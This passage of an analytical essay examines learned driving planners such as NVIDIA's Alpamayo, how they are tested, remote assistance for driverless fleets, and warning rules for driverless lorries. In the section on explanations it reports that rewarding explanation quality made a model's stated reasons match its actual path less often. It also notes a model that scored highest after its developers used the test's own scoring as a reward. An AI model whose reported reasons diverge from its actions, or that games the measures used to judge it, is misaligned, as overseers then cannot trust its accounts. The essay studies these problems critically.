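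4. Equations of motion convert these values into positions, and the car's controller follows them. The process then repeats with new images.

At 7 km/h the car would cover only about 12 m in 6.4 seconds, so it would need several plans in a row to get past the lorry, and each would have to be consistent with the one before.

In the second step, annotators choose labels from a list of seven decisions about speed and eight about steering. The list includes stopping, briefly crossing a lane line to get round a blockage, and making a U-turn, but not reversing. If a driver in one of the recordings had backed up to a wider stretch of road, no label would have fitted. The designers still listed the available responses, although they did not have to list every danger.

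### What the tests measure

Most published results come from open-loop tests, which compare a model's path with a recording or with human ratings. The car never follows the path, so a mistake doesn't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car and redraws what its cameras would see, and the model must respond to the results of its earlier choices. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* explains that this exposes compounding errors that fixed recordings miss. In a separate technical post, NVIDIA calls open-loop evaluation "no longer sufficient" for models that reason in words.

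The cleanest evidence for learning to reason nevertheless comes from an open-loop test. The *nuReasoning* researchers trained versions of one network on the same clips, with and without labels that described the scene, the driver's decision and the risks of the alternatives. They scored each path with the formula

score = C × R × (0.3P + 0.2S + 0.5H)

where C measures the avoidance of collisions that would be the car's fault, R staying on the drivable road, P progress, S smoothness, and H similarity to the human driver's path. The labels raised the average score from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100 and cut the average distance from the driver's path from 1.94 m to 1.56 m. Because only the labels differed, they are very likely the cause. The test cannot show whether the network could recover from a mistake, as the researchers acknowledge.

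Waymo's test gives language models less clear support. In the 2025 results that Xu and colleagues report, the best score was 7.986 out of 10, from a language model whose developers had used the test's scoring method as a reward. Two other language models scored 7.556 and 7.736, while a model without language scored 7.779 and a much simpler network 7.543. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, found that language models' results on this test varied more than those of models without language. The scale also makes every model look better, because the lowest possible score is 4, even for a car that turns right when every rated path turns left.

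The scoring tolerates errors that would matter on the mountain road. At normal speeds, a path gets full marks if, measured along the road, it is within 4 m of a top-rated path after three seconds and within 7.2 m after five. If the car is 35 m from the lorry at 50 km/h, a top-rated path that brakes at 3 m/s² would stop about 3 m short. A path that starts braking 0.45 seconds later would hit the lorry at about 16 km/h and still get full marks, because the scoring doesn't check for collisions.

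*Alpamayo-R1* reports both open-loop and closed-loop tests. In the open-loop test on difficult scenes, training the model to generate explanations as well as paths cut its error from 0.994 m to 0.868 m. That error is measured on whichever of six paths came closest to the recording, but a car has to choose one path without knowing what a human would have done. The closed-loop test used 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each. The model left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for a version that generated only paths. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error.

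Even this test was only partly closed-loop. The other road users repeated their recorded movements, so an oncoming van would not have braked for a car pulling round the lorry. The researchers also excluded any incident after the car had strayed more than 4 m from its recorded path, because the simulated images could be unreliable there. If the recorded driver had waited and the model had driven past the lorry, a crash halfway past might not have counted. NVIDIA has since released simulated road users that react to the car.

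The most recent results, in NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), cover three generations of Alpamayo. The newest model's closed-loop scores come from 913 scenes.

| Model | Parameters | Open-loop error, best of six paths | Closed-loop score | Reasoning about unusual scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 10 billion | 1.22 m | 0.73 | Not given |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 billion | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 0.414 |
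| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 | 0.433 |

If the closed-loop score is still defined as it was in the 2025 paper, the newest model drives about 1.5 km between incidents in these scenes. That is about twice as far as the first generation, so progress has been quick. The table gives little support for NVIDIA's claim that the extra size of Alpamayo 2 Super helps it generalise from sparse examples. The open-loop errors of the last two models are almost identical, and the margins on their closed-loop scores overlap.

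KE:SAI also reports beating Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the same simulator with a model of only 68 million parameters, trained in under a day on eight processors. Evidently, a model can do well in this simulator without including a large language model. But the simulator may never require a model to interpret a stranded driver's gestures, so the result does not show whether the small model could do so.

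A model with broad knowledge can also be poor at precise measurement. In the last column of the table, NVIDIA's reference score for GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, is 0.502, higher than the score for either driving model. But when *nuReasoning* tested two general-purpose Gemini models on locating objects in driving scenes, fewer than 3% of the positions were close enough to count. After training on the dataset, the best open model correctly answered 93% of multiple-choice questions about the layout of a scene, but it predicted five seconds of another road user's movement to within a metre only 0.2% of the time. A car needs that prediction for any oncoming van when deciding whether to pull round the lorry.

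None of these Alpamayo scores comes from software that would run in a car. NVIDIA describes the models as teachers that run in data centres and that developers use to train smaller models for vehicles. It expects the first production cars with such models around late 2026 or early 2027. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) discusses fitting reasoning models within a car's limits on computing power and response time. The smaller model would need its own tests on rare scenes, because it could match its teacher's average performance but lose behaviour that the teacher seldom showed.

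### Whether the explanation drives the car

A written reason is reassuring only if it matches what the car does. *Alpamayo-R1* tests this by translating each path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and comparing them with the explanation. When the model had been trained only on demonstrations, the two matched in 62% of cases. At one stop sign, the model correctly explained that the car should stop and then accelerate, but its path had the car stop halfway and never move off again.

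The researchers then tried different rewards.

| Training | Quality of explanation, out of 5 | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Added reward for good explanations | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Added reward for matching the path | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Added reward for safe paths | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Rewarding explanations only for their quality made them better but less accurate about the car's behaviour. A direct reward for matching that behaviour largely fixed this, though about one explanation in six still didn't match.

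A match also doesn't show that the explanation caused the path. The network that produces the path receives the language model's internal data on both the images and the text, so it could ignore the text. A more direct test would be to replace "stop, because a lorry blocks the lane" with "continue, because the road is clear" and see whether the path changed. If the car still stopped, that would suggest the explanation didn't determine the path.

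*nuReasoning* offers some evidence that generating the text while driving makes little difference to performance. A version that generated its reasoning before choosing a path scored 70.23 and took 1.71 seconds. A comparable version, trained on the same kind of labels but generating no text, scored 70.91 and took 0.20 seconds. On the mountain road, a delay of 1.71 seconds would lower the highest speed at which the car could stop in time from 68 to about 52 km/h. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a delay of only 0.099 seconds in road tests, so better engineering can probably shorten the delay enough.

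For *When and How Severely*, two NVIDIA researchers applied eight kinds of disturbance, including noise and fog, to the camera images in 1,996 recordings and compared the Alpamayo model's output with its output on the clean images. The explanation changed in about a third of the 15,968 cases, and the path then moved 5.3 times as far on average as when the explanation stayed the same. But the path moved about as far when the explanation was partly edited as when it was completely rewritten.

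A changed explanation could therefore be a useful warning sign in testing. It would be harder to use on the road, where the car has no clean image for comparison. The link also doesn't show that the explanation affects the car's path, because fog could disturb each separately.

The explanations used for training rely partly on hindsight. For *nuReasoning*, a Gemini model wrote them with access to what the driver did next, and human experts corrected them. The paper describes them as explanations of observed decisions and doesn't claim to recover the drivers' intentions. A driver might have stopped behind a lorry because a passenger shouted, but the explanation would mention only the lorry.

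Defenders can reply that explanations can be useful even if they don't control the car. The gain from 64.98 to 73.09 came with text generation switched off, so learning to explain scenes seems to help the network understand them. This is a good argument for the training method, but it weakens the claim that engineers can find out why a car acted by reading its explanation.

### Rare events nobody collected

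Scores on collected rare events matter only if they carry over to others. *nuReasoning* tested this by training a network on NAVSIM, a separate and more routine driving dataset, and running it on the paper's own rare events. It scored 52.63, against 64.98 for the same network trained on the rare events without reasoning labels. In the other direction, a network trained on the rare events scored 72.73 on NAVSIM, against 81.95 for the network trained on NAVSIM. Differences in cameras and scoring may explain part of both gaps.

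Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained on 80,000 hours of driving but not on the new dataset, scored only 50.45 overall. However, it scored 90.26 for avoiding collisions, about the same as two conventional end-to-end planners that had trained on the dataset. It fell furthest behind on similarity to Motional's drivers, but a car can drive differently from them without driving badly.

*Alpamayo-R1* separated its training and test data more strictly than most, taking its test recordings from regions excluded from training. The improvement on difficult scenes is therefore evidence that the model had not just memorised places. It may not show how the model handles unfamiliar kinds of event, though, because a new region can still contain familiar ones.

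The way researchers find rare events also limits what the tests can show. For *nuReasoning*, a Gemini model rated each clip's difficulty from its front-camera view, and people reviewed only clips that scored at least 5 out of 10. This search could easily miss events that look ordinary on camera, such as Koopman's damp road. Roadworks, which are easy to recognise, make up a large share of the dataset. When the researchers capped them at 20% of the training clips, the score fell from 73.09 to 68.12, though the cap also reduced the total amount of training data.

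### Changing one behaviour

If a car with hand-written rules crosses solid lines too readily, an engineer can find the rule and change its priority. In a neural network, the same parameters affect many behaviours, so training the car to wait behind lorries could also make it hesitate behind buses or at junctions.

The experiments with rewards showed mild side effects. Rewarding better explanations made the paths match the explanations less often and moved the paths slightly further from those of human drivers. Side effects are not inevitable, since adding the safety reward later cut close encounters sharply and left the other measures almost unharmed. NVIDIA's method also penalises the network for moving far from its earlier behaviour, which limits unwanted changes but can also limit the intended one. Developers can rerun old tests after each change, but those tests cover only behaviour that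 someone thought to check.

### A requirement nobody wrote

Before releasing a car, developers may have to present a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. With a learned driver, they can't point to a requirement for passing a stalled lorry. Part of the specification is in the training data, which outsiders may be unable to inspect. KE:SAI points out that NVIDIA published Alpamayo 1's parameters but not the 80,000 hours of driving data used to train them.

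*When and How Severely* suggests that such a safety case could instead state, for each type of scenario, how much sensor noise the model tolerates and how often its failures are severe. Both figures are necessary. At stop signs and signals, the model tolerated the strongest noise tested, but when its explanation did change, 11.8% of the resulting path changes were severe, compared with 2.9% for keeping in lane. "Severe" means a large change of path, since the study had no data on crashes. It also had only seven recordings of a car moving to the right to get round an obstacle, far too few for a reliable noise limit. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and note that automotive safety standards don't yet cover vision-language-action planners.

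Someone still has to decide what the car should have done before such tests can be used. Waymo's raters did this when they took off 2 points for breaking the law. The requirement that was left unwritten therefore ends up in the marking scheme. Developers then have evidence about the versions of the lorry scene they marked, and must assume that the network treats unmarked versions similarly.

Advocates can answer that a driving examiner does much the same, watching a learner for less than an hour and never seeing most emergencies. But examiners have long experience of how people generalise, and can reasonably expect someone who stops for a lorry to stop for a bus. Networks are less predictable. In the noise study, the model tolerated more noise at complicated junctions than when following another vehicle, the reverse of what an examiner might expect.

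### Rules that check a learned planner

Kannan himself warns that some end-to-end designs lack the "intermediate guardrails" that Level 4 driving requires. One solution is a rule-based checker, similar to the RSS monitor, that rejects a network's dangerous paths before the car follows them.

Suppose the network proposes three options on the mountain road, which are waiting, crawling past the lorry, and going round it at 40 km/h. The checker rejects the third because it leaves too little room for the car and an oncoming vehicle to stop. The network then chooses between the other two. It might infer from the raised bonnet and the driver's phone call that the lorry will be there for hours, an inference that would be very hard to write as a rule. If it is wrong, the car passes a lorry that was about to move, but does so at walking pace.

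NVIDIA says Alpamayo 2 Super can output a general decision, such as yielding or changing lanes, and leave a conventional planner to work out the path. Engineers can then inspect and test the code that controls the car's exact movements, although the choice of manoeuvre is still learned.

These hybrids are easier to defend than a learned planner alone, because the worst outcomes no longer depend entirely on what the network has learned. But the checker still depends on the assumptions in its rules, and if it uses the same cameras as the network, both may miss the same lorry. It can reject a bad path but can't supply a good one the network never proposed, such as reversing to a wider stretch of road. If it rejects every path forward, the car stays behind the lorry. It may also reject an unusual manoeuvre that is right, such as running a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry.

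## The case for stopping and asking a human

If a driverless car's rules reject every way past the stalled lorry, it can stay where it is and contact its operator. Companies that run driverless taxis and lorries rely on this option. In their view, the specification doesn't have to contain the right manoeuvre for every emergency, as long as the car recognises that it can't cope, stops safely and gets help from a person. The company can keep its cars off roads where any of those steps would fail.

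Stopping and asking a human lets developers specify one fallback carefully instead of thousands of emergencies. It also lets a person apply common sense when the software cannot resolve a situation. Koopman doubts that more training will solve the heavy tail of rare situations in the foreseeable future. He thinks driverless taxis are not yet viable for general use without remote assistants, except under tight restrictions.

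### Where the car stops

When a driverless car cannot or should not continue its trip, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. SAE International's definition allows the car to stop in its current path or leave the traffic lane first, so the possible stopping places can be roughly ranked.

| Stopping place, worst first | What the car needs to get there | Danger that remains |
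|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Working brakes | Traffic may hit it from behind, and it may block the road |
| On the shoulder | A shoulder, a gap in the traffic, and correct information about what is beside and beneath the car | Traffic passes close by |
| Off the road, as in a lay-by or car park | A suitable place within reach, and the ability to drive there safely | Little from traffic, though passengers may be stranded |

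Better places to stop take more driving to reach, and the car would have to do that driving just after the system has found that something is wrong. A car that has lost a camera may be safer stopping in its lane than crossing two other lanes to reach a shoulder.

SAE International sets no minimum for how safe the stop has to be. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says he has been pushing for one for four years. He writes that a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as Level 3 instead of Level 4. By that test, the car on the mountain road could wait behind the lorry for as long as a sensible driver would, but not all night with the other lane open.

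### What remote assistants do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Aurora (2026) said its remote assistance staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a vehicle, and compared them with the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Most of the other companies described a similar process.

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request, sometimes with a plan of its own.
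2. An agent looks at the scene through the car's cameras and other sensors.
3. The agent answers a question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
4. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors now detect, then follows it, delays or refuses.

As an example of the last step, Waymo told the senator about a car that held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The company said the car usually resolves the issue itself before the agent replies.

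As a last resort, Tesla allows its staff to drive the car themselves, taking over only when it is moving at 2 mph or less and going no faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a much more limited tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. In February Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

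According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week. That is about 43 cars, and about 340 miles of driving each hour, for every agent on duty. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. A separate team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

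*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, gives average one-way transmission delays ranging from 100 milliseconds at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, to 300 milliseconds for data sent from Motional's cars to its remote agents. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Waymo's figure was 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no study or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance.

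The time a person needs to understand the scene matters more. Waymo says its agents usually reply within seconds, while Koopman thinks a complicated scene could take tens of seconds or longer. At 50 km/h, a car covers 3.5 m in 250 milliseconds and 139 m in ten seconds. No agent could tell it in time to brake for a lorry 60 m ahead, so the car must make the first stop by itself.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Motional came closest, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This suggests that its cars have become much better at getting round obstacles such as stalled lorries, although the percentages don't show how many interactions there were.

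### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman argues that the safety of this arrangement depends on four conditions.

1. The car has to recognise when it needs help.
2. The assistant has to understand the scene, including anything important that happened before the request.
3. The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to resolve the problem.
4. The company has to keep dangerous mistakes by assistants rare, because the car often has no way to correct them.

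He attributes every incident in the news to a failure of one of these conditions. That is unconvincing for a crash that takes a second or two, because no assistant could have acted in time. The conditions are more useful for judging what happens after a car has stopped, or should have stopped.

### The Cruise car that moved again

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her too. Fortune (2024) reported that the taxi detected her and stopped, but its software classified the crash as a side impact. It then began to pull over with the woman pinned between its wheels and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), causing severe injuries.

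Cruise released the findings of an outside investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which included a technical report from the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent identified three errors: the car failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. As a result, it kept driving instead of making an emergency stop.

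Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. This is a good reason to be cautious about the report's account of the companies' conduct, but it casts less doubt on Exponent's findings, which are unfavorable to Cruise.

The first stop was the right response, but the car then caused further harm by trying to reach a better stopping place. A developer who always ranked the shoulder above the lane as a place to stop would have specified this behaviour. The ranking has to depend on whether the car can rule out a person underneath it. If it can't, the car should stay still until someone has checked.

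Koopman's first condition failed here because the software had misidentified what had happened, so nothing prompted it to wait for advice. He considers this condition a huge technical challenge, since machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations its training covered poorly. Other companies face the same difficulty. Waymo told Markey that its cars should pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an agent has confirmed it. Pulling over is sensible if the collision only scraped a door, but the car must be able to tell that apart from a collision that trapped a pedestrian. Maxwell describes another Waymo incident, in which a car drove into floodwater and its passenger escaped through a window.

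### The San Francisco power cut

If developers make cars request help more readily, a single event may produce many requests at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to parts of San Francisco, affecting about 130,000 customers at the peak of the outage, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Traffic lights failed across the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm this first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation came in faster than agents could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday. The figure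 of 7,000 is hard to interpret because Waymo did not say how many crossings were delayed or for how long.

An invented example shows how suddenly such a backlog can form. Suppose 70 agents take 30 seconds over each request, so they can answer 140 a minute. Each car in the blackout needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. With 700 cars, about 127 requests arrive each minute and the agents can keep up. With 1,000 cars, each request waits an average of 1.6 minutes before an agent opens it. With 2,000 cars, the wait is nearly nine minutes. These figures leave out requests from cars in other cities, which may go to the same agents.

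The real delays may have been worse than a simple queue would produce. Smith noticed that some of Waymo's cars were blocking others, so answering one car's request would not always have freed it. He suggested that operators need to decide which cars to release first, which is difficult if their system treats each car separately. He added that if the power cut had disabled the wireless networks, the cars could not have received any help.

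Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Its main remedy was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Too low a threshold for asking will overload a company's agents in a crisis, but raising it too far will miss cases where the car is confidently wrong.

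Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable". Two months earlier, law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author had proposed that regulators require companies to take part in simulated emergencies. Such an exercise could have revealed the backlog without blocking any streets.

The blackout does not allow a fair comparison between companies. Elon Musk said it had not affected Tesla's taxis, but those in San Francisco had human drivers on board. Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, was running a small, invitation-only service, and it was unclear whether the blackout had affected its cars.

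### Cars in the way of ambulances

A car that has stopped safely for its own passengers can still endanger someone else. After a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026, a bystander's video showed a Waymo car stopped across the road in front of an ambulance. Jalopnik's *Waymo Blocks Ambulance From Reaching Mass Shooting* reports that Waymo told Axios the car was on its way to pick up a passenger nearby. Jalopnik suggests that the obstruction may have led to deaths, but it gives no evidence of how long the ambulance waited or whether the delay harmed a patient.

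According to Maxwell's summary of CNN's investigation, this was not an isolated problem. City leaders in Austin said Waymo's cars had obstructed other emergency operations, and San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers often had to deal with stalled Waymo cars. Waymo replied that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and that it had more than halved its own emergency calls about passengers.

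Waymo's reply is relevant to how often passengers have trouble, but much less so to whether an ambulance can get through. Emergency scenes make up a small part of all driving, so even a high failure rate there would hardly change the average over all rides. Koopman's third condition is also harder to meet at these scenes, because a one-minute delay that would merely annoy a commuter could matter to a patient. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, but that helps only when someone is free to do so, and an ambulance crew on its way to a shooting may have nobody to spare.

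### When the assistant is wrong

Every company told Senator Markey that its cars would disregard dangerous advice. But his office's report cites a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

A car can often catch bad advice about something its sensors detect, such as a cyclist entering the suggested path. It is much less able to do so when the advice concerns the very thing it couldn't determine itself. In Koopman's example, a car can't determine whether a traffic light is red. If an assistant wrongly replies that it is green, the car has no better information for rejecting the answer.

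Companies therefore have to prevent the mistakes, and their methods differ. Waymo's agents lose their certification immediately after an error and have to retrain before returning to live work. All Waymo agents recertify every six months, and the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. No federal standard governs any of these choices. Outsiders also don't know how many requests the agents answer, so they can't calculate how often the agents are wrong.

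### Waiting for help on the mountain road

Suppose the driverless car has stopped behind the lorry, with the other lane open. If it has a phone signal, an agent can help by recognising a breakdown from the raised bonnet, understanding the driver's gestures, or telephoning the police to ask for someone to control the traffic. But the agent sees the road through the car's sensors, which cover the same 60 m, so neither the agent nor the car can confirm that the oncoming lane is clear.

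If the agent still suggests crossing the solid line, the car may refuse. Smith raised this possibility when he speculated about the December jams, before Waymo had published its explanation. Letting the car refuse helps meet Koopman's fourth condition because it blocks some bad advice, but it makes the third harder to meet because it limits what an agent can do. In this case, the car could stay stuck even when the agent is right.

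Tesla's remote driving would get past the car's refusal to overtake the lorry, but oncoming traffic from around the bend would still be a danger. At 10 mph, a car needs about seven seconds to cover the roughly 30 m it takes to pass a lorry, but an oncoming vehicle at 50 km/h could arrive in a little over four. Waymo's tool would not help either, because it moves a car onto the shoulder and the mountain road has none.

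Without a phone signal, the car has only the behaviour its developers specified in advance. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over, and Motional says its cars move to a safe position or stay in one. On the mountain road, both policies leave the car stopped in its lane as a second obstacle, because the lorry blocks the way ahead and the nearest wider stretch of road may be back round the bend.

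Motional may send staff when it can't resolve a problem remotely. They may be a few minutes away in a city, but could take an hour to reach a car on a mountain. In that hour, about thirty vehicles would come round the bend behind the stopped car.

Stopping works better in the second variant, where the lorry blocks both lanes. A human driver couldn't get past either and might also wait for a recovery vehicle, but could walk back round the bend and warn the traffic.

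### Warning triangles for driverless lorries

In the third variant, the driverless vehicle itself has broken down. If it is a lorry in the United States, it falls under a federal rule that requires the driver of a stopped commercial vehicle to put out three warning devices within ten minutes (Land Line, *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light*, 2026). Two go on the side facing approaching traffic, about 10 and 100 feet from the vehicle, and the third goes about 100 feet away in the other direction. The devices can be reflective triangles or flares (Federal Register, 2024). Near a bend, the driver must place one 100 to 500 feet away, towards the bend.

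Developers of driverless lorries want to use flashing beacons on the cab instead of a warning triangle, since nobody is on board to place one. The two may work about equally well on a straight motorway, but the position of the warning makes a large difference on the mountain road, because the rock face hides the beacon along with the lorry. The figures below assume that a following driver reacts 1.5 seconds after seeing the warning, then brakes at 3 m/s².

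| Warning | Distance in which to stop | Highest speed from which the driver can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon on the cab | 60 m | 54 km/h |
| Triangle 100 feet (30 m) back | 90 m | 69 km/h |
| Triangle 500 feet (152 m) back | 212 m | 113 km/h |

At night, a driver might notice the beacon's light on the rocks before seeing the lorry, which would narrow the gap. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents lorry drivers, objected to the beacons, arguing that Aurora's research did not cover the necessary range of curves, hills and weather (quoted in Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request*, 2026).

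Aurora and Waymo first applied for an exemption in 2023. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) refused it in December 2024, saying the request lacked the monitoring needed to ensure safety. Aurora sued, then dropped the case after the agency gave it a temporary waiver. Further waivers followed, and FMCSA's *Cover Letter to Aurora Operations Inc* (2026) granted one from 10 April to 9 July 2026.

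Aurora used the first waiver to collect evidence. Land Line's *Driverless trucks seek exemption to avoid regulatory roadblock* (2026) reports that 34 Aurora lorries drove more than 500,000 miles over three months, and that their beacons flashed for nearly ten hours in total without a fault. This shows that the beacons worked, but ten hours is far too little to show whether other drivers avoid a stopped lorry as reliably with beacons as with triangles, especially near a bend.

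The agency has now granted a five-year exemption, which took effect on 7 October 2026. It covers any operator of Level 4 lorries that notifies the agency and meets the conditions. Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* that the beacons have to be visible from front and rear and start flashing within five minutes of a stop. Operators have to report within five days any crash involving a stop that required beacons. The lorries also have to stay within their operational design domains. None of the conditions Garner-Bunch lists requires a warning further back when a lorry stops near a bend.

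Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight in a cargo van, is still suing over the earlier waivers, arguing that they expose him to danger from stopped lorries. On 5 October a federal appeals court refused to suspend the waiver while it considered his case, and that same day he asked it to reconsider.

The agency's reasoning is partly persuasive. It acknowledges that a beacon may fail if the lorry is on its side, but points out that drivers sometimes misplace triangles or are too badly hurt to put them out. It says it has no data showing that beacons fail more often than triangles do. A beacon can also start flashing before a driver could set out a triangle, and nobody has to walk beside fast traffic. The benefit of triangles is uncertain enough that the agency planned an experiment with 256 drivers to measure it, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA to gauge value of truck roadside warning devices*.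 But most of these arguments concern whether a warning is present and working. On the blind bend, a working beacon can be out of sight until an approaching driver is 60 m away.

### Keeping cars off the road

The simplest remedy is to exclude the mountain road from the operational design domain. A developer could allow a road only if it has places to stop, a reliable phone signal and staff who can reach it quickly. The mountain road has nowhere to stop and may lack the other two. Companies already operate under similar restrictions. FMCSA's *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc* (2026) describes an earlier waiver that required operations to take place mainly on Interstate highways, which usually have shoulders and gentler bends. Waymo has limited its service in severe weather after its cars drove into floods, and it suspended motorway trips in several areas while it reviewed how its cars handle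 roadworks.

Exclusion deals with Koopman's conditions before the trip begins, when there is plenty of time to think. But people who live along excluded roads get no service, which may be acceptable to a company choosing where to operate.

The harder case is a closure that diverts traffic onto an excluded road. Suppose a crash shuts the motorway through the valley, and the police send everyone over the mountain. A driverless lorry that is notified of the closure early enough can leave at an earlier exit and park. A lorry already in the queue has to either follow the diversion into conditions outside its domain or stop at the turning and block everyone behind it. If a police officer is directing traffic by hand, a remote assistant could interpret the signals but could not make the mountain road suitable for the lorry.

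The diversion also makes the mountain road more dangerous than it was when the developer decided to exclude it. If the closure raised traffic from thirty vehicles an hour in each direction to 600, about a hundred vehicles, rather than five, would come up behind a stopped vehicle in ten minutes. Every driverless lorry in the motorway queue would reach the turning in the same few hours, so a company with many of them would need enough assistants to answer them all, and enough drivers nearby to move those that could not continue. Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026) reports that Aurora expects to have 200 driverless lorries by the end of 2026 and 30,000 by 2030.

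## Choosing a manoeuvre when the car is unsure what is ahead

A remote assistant can help only after the car has reacted to what is ahead. Until then, the planner must choose a manoeuvre from measurements that are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Delaying the choice is also risky, because at 63 km/h the car travels 17.5 m every second.

### Four kinds of doubt

Suppose a driverless car rounds a mountain bend and its sensors detect a large, blurred shape 60 m ahead. The shape may be only spray, or it could be a lorry, a fallen rock or a road sign at the edge of the lane. A lorry might stay where it is or pull away. A person or an oncoming van could also be behind the shape, hidden from all the car's sensors.

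More data reduces some of these doubts but not others. Nolte and colleagues adopt a scheme that distinguishes uncertainty in the world, in a system's observations and in its inferences. The lorry driver's next move is uncertain because people are unpredictable, and no sensor can measure it. Noise and coarse resolution affect the observations, so a better sensor would show more clearly whether the shape is solid. Inference adds its own errors, since a slight change in a neural network's input can greatly change its output.

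Bad weather affects some decisions more than others. *When and How Severely*, which degraded the camera images going into NVIDIA's Alpamayo model, found that fog did the most harm at stop signals and when passing. The model's stated reason for its path changed under all eight disturbances in 2.5% of the recordings and under none in 26.5%. A developer therefore can't use the same level of doubt for fog in every scene.

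A car can detect an object and still crash because it is unsure how the object will move. Waymo issued its first recall in 2024 after two of its cars collided with the same pickup truck while another vehicle was towing it. According to Engadget's *Waymo issues recall after one its self-driving taxis crashed into a pole*, the software mispredicted the truck's movements because the truck and the towing vehicle pointed in different directions.

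### How likely an obstacle has to be

The simplest decision is whether to brake hard or drive on. Let p be the chance that the shape is solid, C_hit the cost of hitting a solid object, and C_brake the cost of braking for nothing, including the risk of a crash from behind. If the car drives on, its expected cost is pC_hit. If it brakes in time to prevent a crash, its expected cost is (1 − p)C_brake. Braking is the better choice when pC_hit is greater than (1 − p)C_brake, which means

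p > C_brake/(C_brake + C_hit)

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking, the car should brake for anything with more than a 1 in 1,001 (about 0.1%) chance of being solid.

Most of its hard stops will then be false alarms, even with a good detector. Suppose there is an obstacle beyond one bend in 10,000, and the detector reports one at 99% of the blocked bends and 1% of the clear ones. Over 10,000 bends, it will report about one real obstacle and 100 false ones. Each report has only a 1% chance of being right, but that is still ten times the threshold, so the car will brake. On a road with five bends per kilometre, it would brake hard with nothing in the way about every 20 km.

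Few passengers would put up with that, and it would endanger anyone following. But the harm from braking depends on the traffic, so developers don't need the same threshold everywhere. With a van close behind, they might rate the harm of needless hard braking at 50 instead of 1. The threshold would then rise to 4.8%, so the car should not brake hard on a report with a 1% chance of being right.

Slowing gently does much less harm than braking hard, so it makes sense at a lower probability of danger, provided the car can still stop if the next reading confirms the danger. Confused human drivers often do this. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan says he was confused when he first met a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave across a motorway to hold traffic back. He slowed down and stayed behind them, whereas a Waymo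 car in the same situation tried to get past.

Slowing down is not enough if the car then drives into the danger. Waymo reported this failure to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On faster roads, its cars could slow down after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable, but then fail to stop.

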